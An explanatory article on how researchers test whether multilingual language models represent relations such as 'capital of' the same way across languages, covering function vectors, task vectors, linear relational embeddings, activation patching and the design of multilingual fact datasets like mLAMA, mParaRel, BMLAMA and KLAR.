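# Cross-lingual relation datasets: testing whether language models represent relations the same way in every language

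## What a relation direction is and what language independence would mean

A language model trained on many languages can often state the same fact in several of them. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "La capital de Francia es" with "París". Researchers can't tell from these answers alone whether the model has one internal representation of "capital of" for both sentences or a separate one for each language. Cross-lingual relation datasets help them find out by providing the same facts or word pairs in two or more languages, so they can run a model on each version and compare what happens inside it.

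The facts usually come as fact triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (France, capital, Paris). Researchers turn a triple into a prompt by inserting its subject into a template such as "The capital of {} is". Parallel facts are the same triple in two or more languages.

Much of the research looks for a relation direction, a vector (a list of numbers) in the model's activations that represents a relation regardless of its subject. The same vector would therefore apply to France, Japan and Peru. Researchers have proposed three rather different objects as relation directions. They have also used "language-independent" in at least four senses, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others hold.

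### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to it. Part of that output comes from attention heads, small units that move information from other positions to the current one. The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position by itself. For the last token of a prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

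h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ, 1) + … + a(ℓ, J)

where h is the residual stream, m the perceptron's output and a(ℓ, j) the output of head j. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model that appears in much of this work, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so 448 heads in all. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In "The capital of France is", that position holds the word "is". Information about France and about capitals has to get there before "Paris" can come out.

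A researcher can overwrite an activation because it is only a set of numbers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the technique, in which a researcher saves activations from one run of the model, writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on a different input, and observes the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If the output stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. A full experiment repeats the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

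Patching matters here because a vector can align with a relation without the model using it. Patching tests whether changing the vector changes the model's output, which a correlation such as vector similarity can't show.

### Three candidates for the representation of a relation

The simplest candidate is the task vector, from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023). In an in-context task, the model must infer what to do from examples in its prompt, such as "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, France →". Hendel et al. hypothesized that the earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query, "France".

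To extract the vector, they ended the prompt with a dummy query, as in "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, Spain →" for capitals. They saved the activation at the last arrow after some layer L, then gave the model a prompt with no examples, "France →", and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one. France was not in the first prompt, so if the model outputs "Paris", the vector can have supplied only the relation. *Task vectors and analogy making in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows the effect in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model continues "France ->" with "Italy", but produces the capital when the vector is patched in.

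Across 18 tasks, the procedure kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. In a harder test, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for gerunds, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time. A task vector is still crude, because it copies everything at that position, including any information there about the layout and language of the examples.

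Todd and colleagues tried to isolate the part that does the work. Their function vector is a sum of outputs from a few attention heads, and for capitals the procedure runs like this:

1. Write prompts with ten correct country–capital pairs and a query such as "France", and keep those where the model ranks the right answer highest. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over 100 prompts. Every head now has a mean output ā for the capital task.
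2. Write prompts with the same layout but shuffle the answers, so that Italy stands beside Tokyo and Japan beside Rome. The examples no longer show any consistent relation, and the probability of "Paris" after "France" tends to fall.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, and this time replace the output of one head with its mean ā from the correct prompts. The gain in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect: P("Paris" with the replacement) − P("Paris" without it).
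4. Average this effect over shuffled prompts and over tasks (18 tasks in GPT-J, with 25 shuffled prompts each), and rank the heads. GPT-J's top ten go forward. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 the number was 100.
5. Add up the mean outputs of those heads for the capital task: v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀.

They add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 in GPT-J): h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + v. With no examples in the prompt, adding the capital vector produced the right capital 83.2% of the time. Across six tasks, it raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, whereas adding the plain average activation of the last token raised it only to 9.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the test includes only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, and it counts an answer as correct if the first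 token matches (first-token scoring).

The vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. Adding the capital vector makes it continue with Amsterdam instead.

The vector v seems to trigger computation in the layers above it rather than carry out the task itself. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose nearly all their effect in late layers, which supports this view. They also argue against treating v as a fixed offset that leads from the point for France to the point for Paris. If a fixed offset v led from every word to its antonym, then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0 and v would be zero. Yet they found an antonym vector that works.

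Some of the vector's content is nonetheless close to the answers. When they converted the capital vector directly into vocabulary probabilities, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". A substitute vector built to give almost the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary reached only 29.0% accuracy, so the capital vector's effect does not come from those words alone. But "Moscow" is an English name, so a vector from English prompts may well carry the output language along with the relation. This is the main concern when using the vector on French prompts.

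The third candidate is a map. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the activation s at the last token of the subject, "France", in a middle layer, and the activation o in the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model reads off "Paris". A great deal of non-linear computation F lies between the two. They asked whether a straight-line approximation would do. Around some subject s₀,

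F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

where the matrix W (the Jacobian of F) records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes. They averaged W, and the constant left over, across eight subjects with the same relation, and multiplied W by a scale factor β to get the linear relational embedding:

o ≈ βWs + b

The factor β is needed because W underestimates how much the output changes from subject to subject. For GPT-J they set it to 2.25. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without this factor, the average output for the eight reference subjects dominates, and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

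For France, one fits W and b on eight other countries, applies the map to the activation for "France", and converts the result into a token. Hernandez and colleagues define faithfulness as the rate at which this token matches the model's own prediction. It was 0.84 in GPT-J for the template "The capital of {} is". They also used the inverse of W to edit activations, for example to compute a change to the activation for "France" that should make the model output "Berlin". Such edits succeeded at a rate of 0.94 for this template.

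Capitals are among the easy cases. Almost half of the 47 relations passed 60% faithfulness, but no linear method got above 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly when prompted. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father. The low scores may be partly due to how the linear methods were fitted. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more data per relation and a different training objective, and found a linear encoding of answers where Hernandez and colleagues had reported that there was none.

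Because the map βWs + b is not itself a direction, Rohweder and colleagues tested which of its terms carries the relation. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined terms from the capital map and the largest-city map. The constant b from the capital map, added to the subject term βWs from the largest-city map, gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the intact capital map. The reverse combination gave the correct largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the intact largest-city map. The constant therefore carries most of the relation and the subject term mostly carries the subject, although the constant alone produced no correct capitals or largest cities.

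A relation's map may capture something less specific than the relation itself. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that many maps pick out a coarse property, such as the country associated with a subject, whether the subject is a capital city or a dish. If an English map works on French subjects, the two languages may share only a coarse property of this kind.

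### Four things "language-independent" can mean

Suppose a researcher has extracted one capital vector from English prompts and another from French prompts. The statement that the model represents the relation independently of language could now mean any of these:

- The two vectors point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.
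- The vector from the source language, English, still works in a prompt in the target language, French.
- The same attention heads produce both vectors.
- The model encodes the relation and the output language separately, so that one can change while the other stays.

High cosine similarity between two languages' relation vectors is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Suppose the English vector is r + e and the French vector is r + f, where r stands for the relation, e for "answer in English" and f for "answer in French". If the three parts are perpendicular, with r of length 1 and e and f of length 3, the cosine is 1/10, so the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Adding the English vector to a French prompt still supplies the full relation, because the vector contains all of r. Now suppose instead that the vectors share a part q of length 3, which comes from the question-and-answer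 layout of the prompts, and that each language has its own relation part of length 1, perpendicular to q and to the other language's relation part. The cosine is 0.9, but transfer may fail completely because q has nothing to do with capitals.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across the two formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format rather than concept, with a mean cosine of 0.90 within a format group. A high cosine between the English and French capital vectors may therefore reflect a shared prompt format. It is weak evidence of a shared relation direction unless it is clearly higher than the cosine between different relations, such as the English capital vector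 and the French antonym vector.

Opiełka and colleagues also found that patching activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones picked out the same heads as patching within one format. The same heads can evidently write very different vectors, depending on the prompt. Todd and colleagues rank heads by an average over all tasks, so a researcher who reuses their ten heads on French prompts assumes that the languages share heads. Testing this assumption requires ranking the heads separately in each language and comparing the lists.

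Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* that a translation vector from one English-to-X direction improved the rank of correct tokens in other target languages, and that the directions shared most of their top heads. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer between languages for a classification task. These findings don't require the vectors to be parallel.

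Transfer needs a rule about which answers count, and (France, capital, Paris) happens to be a poor test of it, since English and French spell "Paris" alike. The United Kingdom is better. If the English vector makes a French prompt yield "London" where "Londres" belongs, the relation has crossed over and English has come with it. Opiełka and colleagues saw the same effect in the other direction. For the query "salty", an antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet", while one from French prompts raised tokens that begin French words, such as "su" and "dou". (Their test prompts also contained English-to-French translation pairs, so French was already in play.)

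In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models encode a relation separately from the output language. They took the last-token activation from "France's capital is" and patched it into "El idioma oficial de Francia es", which asks in Spanish for the official language of France. If the activation holds the relation but no output language yet, the model should give the capital in Spanish, "París". In two decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, patches from middle layers often produced answers of this form.

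They were rare in mT5, a model with a separate encoder and decoder. But patching an English activation into "La capital de Alemania es" often made mT5 give Germany's capital in English. Fierro and colleagues interpret this as a function that transfers between languages and carries the relation and output language together. This test is weaker than the other one because both prompts ask for a capital anyway, and they leave open whether mT5 really entangles the relation and output language. A model could also separate the two without transfer between languages. It could determine the relation in one layer and the output language in a later one, but still represent "capital of" differently in French and English text.

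### Why the tests need parallel data

If the English vector came from European capitals and the French one from African capitals, or if the English template was about capitals and the French one about largest cities, any difference between the vectors could come from the facts rather than the language. Parallel data are meant to keep the facts the same and change only the language. For interventions, the researcher also needs the object's name in both languages, to distinguish "Londres" from "London" and either from an error. Fierro and colleagues also needed several relations for the same subject in their experiment, because a patch can swap "capital" for "official language" only if the dataset has both facts about France.

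Researchers get such data from two kinds of dataset. The first contains facts whose triples and templates were translated from an English collection, as in mLAMA and mParaRel. These datasets suit affine maps and patching, which use sentences where the subject's position is known. The second contains translated in-context tasks, which are lists of input–output word pairs that a researcher can string together as examples in any language, like the antonyms of Opiełka and colleagues. Task vectors and function vectors usually come from these lists. Country–capital pairs can be used in either kind of dataset, so capitals are a convenient relation for comparing methods. They may be unrepresentative, though, because the affine map fits them much better than it fits fathers or chief executives.

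## How multilingual fact datasets are built

Most multilingual collections of fact triples derive from LAMA, an English dataset that Fabio Petroni and colleagues released in 2019 to test which facts a language model had learned in training. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) extended it to 53 languages as mLAMA in *Multilingual LAMA*. Researchers still use mLAMA, according to *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025). But Kassner and colleagues built it to count the correct answers of models that fill in blanks, and it meets only some of the requirements for extracting a relation vector from a model that writes text from left to right.

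### From LAMA to mLAMA

LAMA takes its triples from two collections. T-REx, which matches facts in the public database Wikidata with sentences from Wikipedia, provides 34,039 triples across 41 relations, and GoogleRE provides another 5,528 across three. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote a template by hand with slots for the subject and object, such as "[X] was born in [Y]".

Kassner and colleagues translated the templates and the names separately. They put each template through Google Translate with the slots "[X]" and "[Y]" still in it, and corrected any output that didn't contain each slot exactly once. Native speakers also checked the German, Hindi and Japanese templates, though their corrections had little effect on accuracy. Kassner and colleagues took the names of subjects and objects, such as "Londres" for London, from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph, where an entry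 can list what an entity is called in many languages.

Many entries have no name in a given language, so triples containing them are dropped. Even in English, only 37,498 of the 39,567 triples remained, covering 43 relations according to *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024). The model under study, mBERT, covers 104 languages, and Google Translate could handle 77 of them. Kassner and colleagues could translate just 34% of the triples on average. They kept only languages with coverage above 20%, which left 53 languages with an average coverage of 43%, or roughly 16,000 triples each.

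The surviving triples differ from one language to the next. If triples were missing at random, two languages with 43% coverage would share about 18% of the English triples (0.43 × 0.43). The real overlap is probably larger, because famous entities have names in most languages, but a triple in the Finnish part of mLAMA may still be missing from the Thai part.

### Typed querying

mBERT is the multilingual version of BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once and predicts words that a researcher has blanked out. In the original LAMA procedure, the researcher blanks out the object and takes the most probable token in the model's entire vocabulary as the answer. Kassner and colleagues call this untyped querying. It works only for objects that are a single token, a restriction that hits some languages harder than others. "Hamburg" is one token for mBERT, but the French "Hambourg" splits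 into "Ham" and "bourg".

Untyped querying also penalizes a model for reasons other than not knowing the fact. When completing "[X] was born in", the English BERT answered with cities while mBERT answered with years, which fit the sentence but not the relation, which is place of birth. Fixed templates cause a similar problem in French, which uses "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde" where English uses "in" each time. A template with a single preposition is ungrammatical with most countries, which makes those answers less probable.

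In typed querying, the model has to choose from a candidate set instead. Kassner and colleagues used all the objects that occur with a relation, so for "born in" the candidates are the birthplaces in the dataset. To score a candidate e that consists of l tokens, they put l blanks in the template and average the log-probabilities of its tokens:

score(e) = (log p(e₁) + … + log p(e_l)) / l

The candidate with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the model's answer. Suppose "Ham" and "bourg" have log-probabilities of −1 and −3. Their average is −2, so "Hambourg" scores higher than a one-token candidate at −2.5. If the score were the sum, "Hambourg" would score lower, at −4, because it has more tokens. A weakness of this method is that the model fills all the blanks at once, so the probability of "bourg" in the second blank doesn't take into account that "Ham" is in the first.

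For objects of more than one token, typed querying raised average precision from 0.03 to 0.17. Some of this gain must come from the test being easier, because a model can now reach the right answer by elimination. The number of candidates matters a great deal for the same reason. *mGPT* (2022), which presents a text-generating model, cut mLAMA's hundreds of candidates per query to the right answer and two random wrong ones. Its models scored 0.6 or higher in the Germanic and Romance languages, among others. But random guessing yields 0.33 in this version, so these scores aren't comparable to those of Kassner and colleagues.

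### Precision relative to English

mBERT's raw scores in Finnish and Thai are not comparable because each language has its own set of triples. Kassner and colleagues therefore report relative precision. For each relation, they compute precision at one, the share of triples for which the top-scoring candidate is correct, and then average over relations. They divide the result for a language by mBERT's English result on the same triples.

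The choice of denominator can change the result considerably. Suppose the triples available in Finnish are mostly about well-known places, and mBERT gets 25% of them right in Finnish. Dividing by its English score on all of LAMA, 35%, gives a ratio of 0.71. But if mBERT gets 50% right in English on those same Finnish-available triples, the relative precision is only 0.5. The first ratio overstates Finnish performance because it compares easier facts in Finnish with the full set in English.

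By this measure, mBERT ranged from about 20% of its English performance to almost 100%, reaching at least 60% in 21 of the 53 languages. In English it got 35.0% of LAMA right, against 38.5% for the English-only BERT. When Kassner and colleagues took the majority answer across languages, the score rose to 41.1%, so mBERT must often have failed on different facts in different languages. They concluded that mBERT doesn't store facts independently of language, also citing its tendency to name Italy as a country of origin when asked in Italian.

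The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model with one shared representation of "capital of" might still fail to produce the capital's name in Thai. The scores are mainly of historical interest, since mBERT has only 110 million parameters.

### X-FACTR and the problem of grammar

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) built *X-FACTR*, a multilingual version of LAMA, at about the same time and made nearly the opposite choices. They covered only 23 languages, but people wrote the templates and designed them to adapt to the names inserted. In Russian, "was born" is "родился" for a man and "родилась" for a woman, and the birthplace needs a case ending. The Russian template for "[X] was born in [Y]" lists the verb forms and gives the case for each slot. A program then finds the person's gender in Wikidata, picks the verb form and inflects the names. For other nouns,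 it infers the grammatical gender from the word's ending or the kind of entity.

Native speakers judged 88% of the resulting sentences natural and correct on average, with Spanish at 97.9% and Russian at 81.9%. Kassner and colleagues compared the human templates with Google Translate's on 14 shared languages, using typed querying, and found nearly equal precision, at 0.23 for the human templates and 0.24 for the machine-translated ones. This suggests that machine-translated templates are adequate for ranking candidates, but it is less reassuring for studies that compare activations, because an awkward sentence may change a model's internal state without changing the top-ranked candidate.

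Jiang and colleagues also dropped the candidate set and had the model produce the answer itself. They allowed answers of several tokens because a test limited to single tokens would exclude 99% of the Chinese data. Only 210 of the 23,142 Chinese facts in X-FACTR have a single-token object in mBERT's vocabulary, compared with 18,903 of the 45,684 English facts.

mBERT cannot determine how many blanks to fill, so Jiang and colleagues tried every number from one up to five or ten, depending on the language, and kept the answer in which the model had the most confidence. They accepted any valid object, such as any of the countries with which America has diplomatic relations, and any alias that Wikidata lists for it. Even so, every multilingual model scored below 15% in English and Spanish. Giving the model the correct number of blanks raised accuracy by an average of 75% relative to the original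 scores, so many of the errors involved the length of the answer.

To build X-FACTR, Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 subject–object pairs for each of 46 relations, favouring pairs that appear often in Wikipedia. They didn't require the entities to have names in all 23 languages, so X-FACTR shares mLAMA's problem of uneven coverage, with 45,684 facts in English, 13,034 in Greek and 4,053 in Ilokano, a language of the Philippines.

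### Paraphrases

If a dataset has only one template per relation, a researcher can't tell whether an activation reflects the relation "born in" or just the template's wording. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) addressed this with mParaRel, which has about nine templates per relation in 46 languages, such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]".

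The English paraphrases come from ParaRel, a dataset of 38 relations described in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). Its compilers took some paraphrases from an older, automatically generated collection, removed the wrong ones, and wrote others themselves. They then mixed sample sentences with decoys from other relations and asked annotators which were paraphrases. Agreement was 95.5% on the paraphrases and 98.3% on the decoys.

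Fierro and Søgaard ran the English templates through five translation systems. They kept any translation that at least two systems produced, and always kept Microsoft's because native speakers had found its output good in several languages. They added the mLAMA templates and took names from Wikidata. Fourteen native speakers then reviewed half of the templates in 11 languages, rejecting 16% on average and amending another 20%.

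Fierro and Søgaard considered translating complete sentences instead of templates, which would let a translation system handle the grammar. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency* describes a gradual shift in the field towards this approach. But Fierro and Søgaard found it hard to locate the subject and object in the translated sentence. This is a serious drawback for work on activations, because a researcher who wants to patch the last token of "France" has to know where it is.

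The paraphrases can be used to measure consistency, the share of template pairs for which the model gives the same answer about the same subject. If three templates about Einstein's birthplace yield Ulm, Ulm and Berlin, one of the three pairs agrees and the consistency is 0.33. mBERT's consistency was 0.53 in English and averaged 0.43 over all languages. Japanese nearly matched English at 0.52, partly because mBERT kept repeating the same frequent wrong answer. Counting only pairs in which both answers are also correct lowers Japanese to 0.10 and English to 0.28.

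Two studies can get different answers from the same model if they score multi-token objects differently. Fierro and Søgaard average the probabilities of an object's tokens, whereas Kassner and colleagues average the logarithms of those probabilities. If a two-token name has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and its one-token rival has a probability of 0.2, the longer name wins under the first method with an average of 0.455. It loses under the second, where its average corresponds to a probability of 0.095.

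Fierro and colleagues later adapted mParaRel for their patching experiments with text-generating models. They added aliases, restricted most languages to triples available in all of them, and removed facts whose answer is part of the question, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". A model can get these right by copying a word from the subject, without using the relation. Jiang and colleagues found that only 3% of the facts mBERT recalled were correct in more than five languages, and that the answer in these was usually part of the subject's name. Without the filter, the facts that a model gets right across many languages would therefore be a poor sample for studying relations.

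The RML-LAMA dataset, from *One Mind, Many Tongues* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has several wordings for each fact. It covers 7,849 facts for eight relations in seven languages, with more than 170,000 queries, or about three per fact in each language. Cao and colleagues were looking for knowledge neurons, which are units in a model's perceptrons that contribute strongly to the answer for a fact. An earlier study had located these with one Chinese and one English query per fact, and called the units found in both languages language-independent. Because different wordings can pick out different units, Cao and colleagues averaged each unit's contribution over several queries and measured how much it varied. Researchers can apply the same idea to relation vectors. If vectors from two English wordings differ as much as vectors from an English and a French wording, then wording alone can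 explain the difference between the languages.

### BMLAMA, a set with no gaps

mLAMA, X-FACTR and mParaRel all contain facts that are missing in some of their languages. One can restrict each comparison to the facts that two languages share, and Jiang and colleagues did so when they measured how often two languages get the same facts right. But then English and Dutch are compared on one set of facts and English and Greek on another, as Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) object in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. The difference between the two results may come from the facts.

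Qi and colleagues built BMLAMA (the B stands for "balanced") from X-FACTR and mLAMA, keeping only queries that exist in every language along with all their candidate answers. The 17-language version has 6,792 queries across 41 relations. The 53-language version has only 3,070 queries across 30 relations, about 8% of the number of triples in the English part of mLAMA. Each additional language removes facts, leaving those about entities that have a name in every language. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these probably favour the Western world.

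Each query has about ten candidates. For "Steve Jobs worked for" they include Apple, Nintendo, Alexandria and Germany, so a model can rule some of them out without knowing anything about Steve Jobs. Qi and colleagues use the whole ranking of the candidates for a measure called RankC, which compares two languages regardless of whether the answers are correct. For each j from 1 to the number of candidates N, they compute P@j, the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. RankC is a weighted average,

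RankC = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

where w_j is proportional to e^(N − j), so that the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 with every step down the ranking.

With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the English ranking is London, Paris, Rome and the French ranking is Londres, Rome, Paris, the values of P@j are 1, 0.5 and 1, and RankC is 0.88. If the French ranking is instead Paris, Londres, Rome, the values are 0, 1 and 1, and RankC drops to 0.33. With ten candidates, the top position has 63% of the weight.

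Qi and colleagues found the lowest average RankC score, 25%, for BLOOM-3b, a text-generating model with three billion parameters. Under the formula, two unrelated rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average, so this isn't far above chance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still uses RankC, with candidates ranked by average likelihood. Like accuracy, RankC describes a model's answers and not its activations.

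### Datasets for text-generating models

BMLAMA's facts are parallel, but it reuses its predecessors' sentences, many of which have the object in the middle. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for building KLAR. The other is that some BMLAMA relations have several correct answers. For example, most countries border more than one other country, but a BMLAMA triple lists only one, and the scoring treats the rest as errors.

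Wang and colleagues built KLAR from the 17-language version of BMLAMA. BMLAMA doesn't label its queries by relation, so they grouped sentences with the same template and had the language model GPT-3.5 match each group to a Wikidata property. They discarded the groups it couldn't match, which left 42 relations. For each relation, they used GPT-3.5 to write five English templates, checked these by hand, and had the model translate them into the other 16 languages. They reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese translations by hand and checked the others by translating them back into English. They then dropped relations with several correct answers or fewer than 30 facts. KLAR now has 2,619 facts across 20 relations in 17 languages.

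Every prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", as in "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". The object always comes last, whatever the word order of the language. A name after a colon also usually needs no preposition or case ending, which avoids much of the grammar that Jiang and colleagues had to handle. However, all prompts in a language end in the same words, so the shared format will account for part of the cosine similarity between two last-token activations.

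Wang and colleagues score the complete answer because scoring only the first token can count a wrong answer as correct. For example, when asked in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif mountain range is on, BLOOM answers "南美洲" (South America) instead of "南极洲" (Antarctica), and both begin with the same token. To compare two languages, they use the overlap measure of Jiang and colleagues, which divides the number of facts correct in both languages by the number correct in at least one.

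The relations in KLAR vary widely in size. Official languages account for 602 of the 2,619 facts, while birthplaces and manufacturers have 35 each. Four of the relations have a language as their answer, and together they make up 36% of the dataset. An average over all facts would mostly reflect official languages and capitals, so it is better to compute results for each relation first. The filter for single answers works on whole relations, so it can let through facts with more than one answer. For example, it kept the official language relation, although Canada has two official languages.

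In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from scratch and kept it small enough to check by hand. They had OpenAI's o1 model list about 50 subject–answer pairs for each of ten relations and told it to include all regions of the world. The relations include a country's currency, a book's original language, an animal's class and a musician's instrument. The Japanese composer Joe Hisaishi is one of the musicians. Lu and colleagues checked each pair with Google Search. They then had o1 write the prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and verified these too, though a few clumsy or mismatched prompts remained.

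The dataset contains 477 facts in six languages, fewer than a fifth of KLAR's 2,619. Its reported size of 2,862 triples is larger than KLAR's only because it counts each fact once per language. The prompts are statements that stop before the answer, such as "The official currency of Brazil is called the", and each relation has only one template per language.

| Dataset | Languages | Relations | Facts | Source of the translations | Position of the answer | Paraphrases |
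|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mLAMA | 53 | 43 | 37,498 in English, 43% coverage on average | Google Translate for templates, databases for names | Varies | None |
| X-FACTR | 23 | 46 | 45,684 in English, 4,053 in Ilokano | Human templates, automatic inflection | Varies | None |
| mParaRel | 46 | 38 | Differs by language | Five translation systems, partial human review | Varies | About 9 per relation |
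| BMLAMA-17 | 17 | 41 | 6,792 in every language | X-FACTR and mLAMA | Varies | None added |
| BMLAMA-53 | 53 | 30 | 3,070 in every language | X-FACTR and mLAMA | Varies | None added |
| RML-LAMA | 7 | 8 | 7,849 | Rephrased version of LAMA | A blank in the sentence | About 3 per fact |
| KLAR | 17 | 20 | 2,619 in every language | GPT-3.5, with checks | Last | 5 per relation |
| Lu and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 477 in every language | o1, with hand checks | Last | None |

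### Which designs allow a relation vector to be extracted

A text-generating model processes only the text to the left of each position, so to extract a relation vector from it, a researcher needs a position in the prompt that comes after the whole relation but before the answer. BERT and mBERT don't have this constraint because they use the text on both sides of a blank.

Many mLAMA templates don't state the relation before the answer. The English template for a work's country of origin is "[X] was created in [Y]", which still states the relation when cut off before the answer. In the German template, "[X] wurde in [Y] erstellt", the word for "created" ("erstellt") comes after the answer. Cut off at the same point, the German reads "[X] wurde in", which could also begin a sentence about where X was sold or banned. The activation at "in" can't contain the relation because the model hasn't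 processed "erstellt" yet. A researcher who compared this activation with the English one would find that the two languages share nothing, because of German word order.

Researchers can still test a text-generating model on such a template by inserting each candidate answer and comparing the probabilities of the complete sentences. This shows which answer the model makes most probable, but it provides no single activation to extract or patch.

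Languages that put the verb at the end, such as Japanese and Turkish, should be affected most. Results from Fierro and colleagues on their version of mParaRel hint at this. The decoder-only models they tested got 6 of 1,790 Japanese examples right, while mT5, whose encoder can read a complete sentence, got 358 of 4,124. The models also differ in their training data, so word order may explain only part of the gap.

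Prompts that put the answer last can still differ in the order of the subject and the relation. In Lu and colleagues' English prompt "The official language in Canada is", the relation comes before the subject, while in the Chinese "加拿大的官方语言是", Canada comes first. This difference doesn't affect a vector taken from the last token, but it matters for the linear relational embedding, which starts from the activation at the subject. In English, that activation can already contain information about official languages that the Chinese one can't. KLAR's five templates include both "What is the capital of Canada?" and "Where is Canada's capital located?", so one can check within English how much the order matters.

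mLAMA's missing triples cause a different kind of error. A relation vector is usually an average over subjects, and it keeps traces of the facts that went into it. If the English average includes 200 capitals and the Thai one only the 60 with a Thai name, the two vectors will differ even in a model that treats both languages identically. Taking the intersection solves this for one pair of languages, but brings back the objection of Qi and colleagues as soon as there is a third.

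KLAR is the best of these datasets to start with for most work on relation vectors. It has the same facts in every language, a usable last token, several wordings, and 20 relations, which is enough to compute a baseline of cosines between different relations. Its main drawback is that its question format gives prompts a shared ending. Lu and colleagues' dataset avoids this by using statements, so it is a useful second test. BMLAMA has more relations and far more languages, but it needs new templates first. mParaRel needs filtering like that used by Fierro and colleagues, and only its templates that put the answer last can be used.

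Filtering can also make a dataset too small. Researchers generally use only facts that the model answers correctly, and a comparison between two languages requires correct answers in both. Hernandez and colleagues fitted their maps on eight subjects per relation, so even KLAR's 35 birthplaces seem plenty before filtering. But Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, got 21.3% of Lu and colleagues' non-English prompts right. That leaves about ten facts per relation in each language, which is barely enough to fit a map and test it on new facts.

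A researcher can also use only the names from any of these datasets, without the templates. A triple written as "France → Paris" can serve as an example in an in-context task. The answer then comes last in every language, and there is no verb to inflect. Sentence word order no longer matters, but the gaps in mLAMA and X-FACTR remain.

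## Comparing internal states across languages

The simplest comparison between languages looks at activations without changing them. A researcher runs the model on parallel prompts, such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:" and its French translation, and saves the activation at the last token of each. The cosine similarity of these activations x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

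where x · y is the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results) and |x| is the length of x. It is tempting to take a value near 1 as a sign that the model represents the fact in the same way in both languages. But the prompts also share a layout, and in most models even unrelated texts produce similar activations.

### A worked example

Suppose each last-token activation is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a common part of length 3 that every prompt produces, a relation part of length 1 and a language part of length 1. Its squared length is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. An English and a French prompt about capitals share the common part and the relation part, so their dot product is 9 + 1 = 10 and their cosine is 10/11, or 0.91. An English prompt about capitals and a French one about currencies share only the common part, but their cosine is still 9/11, or 0.82, so sharing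 a relation raises the cosine by only 0.09.

Subtracting the common part leaves a squared length of 2. The cosine is then 1/2 for the same relation and 0 for different relations, a much clearer contrast.

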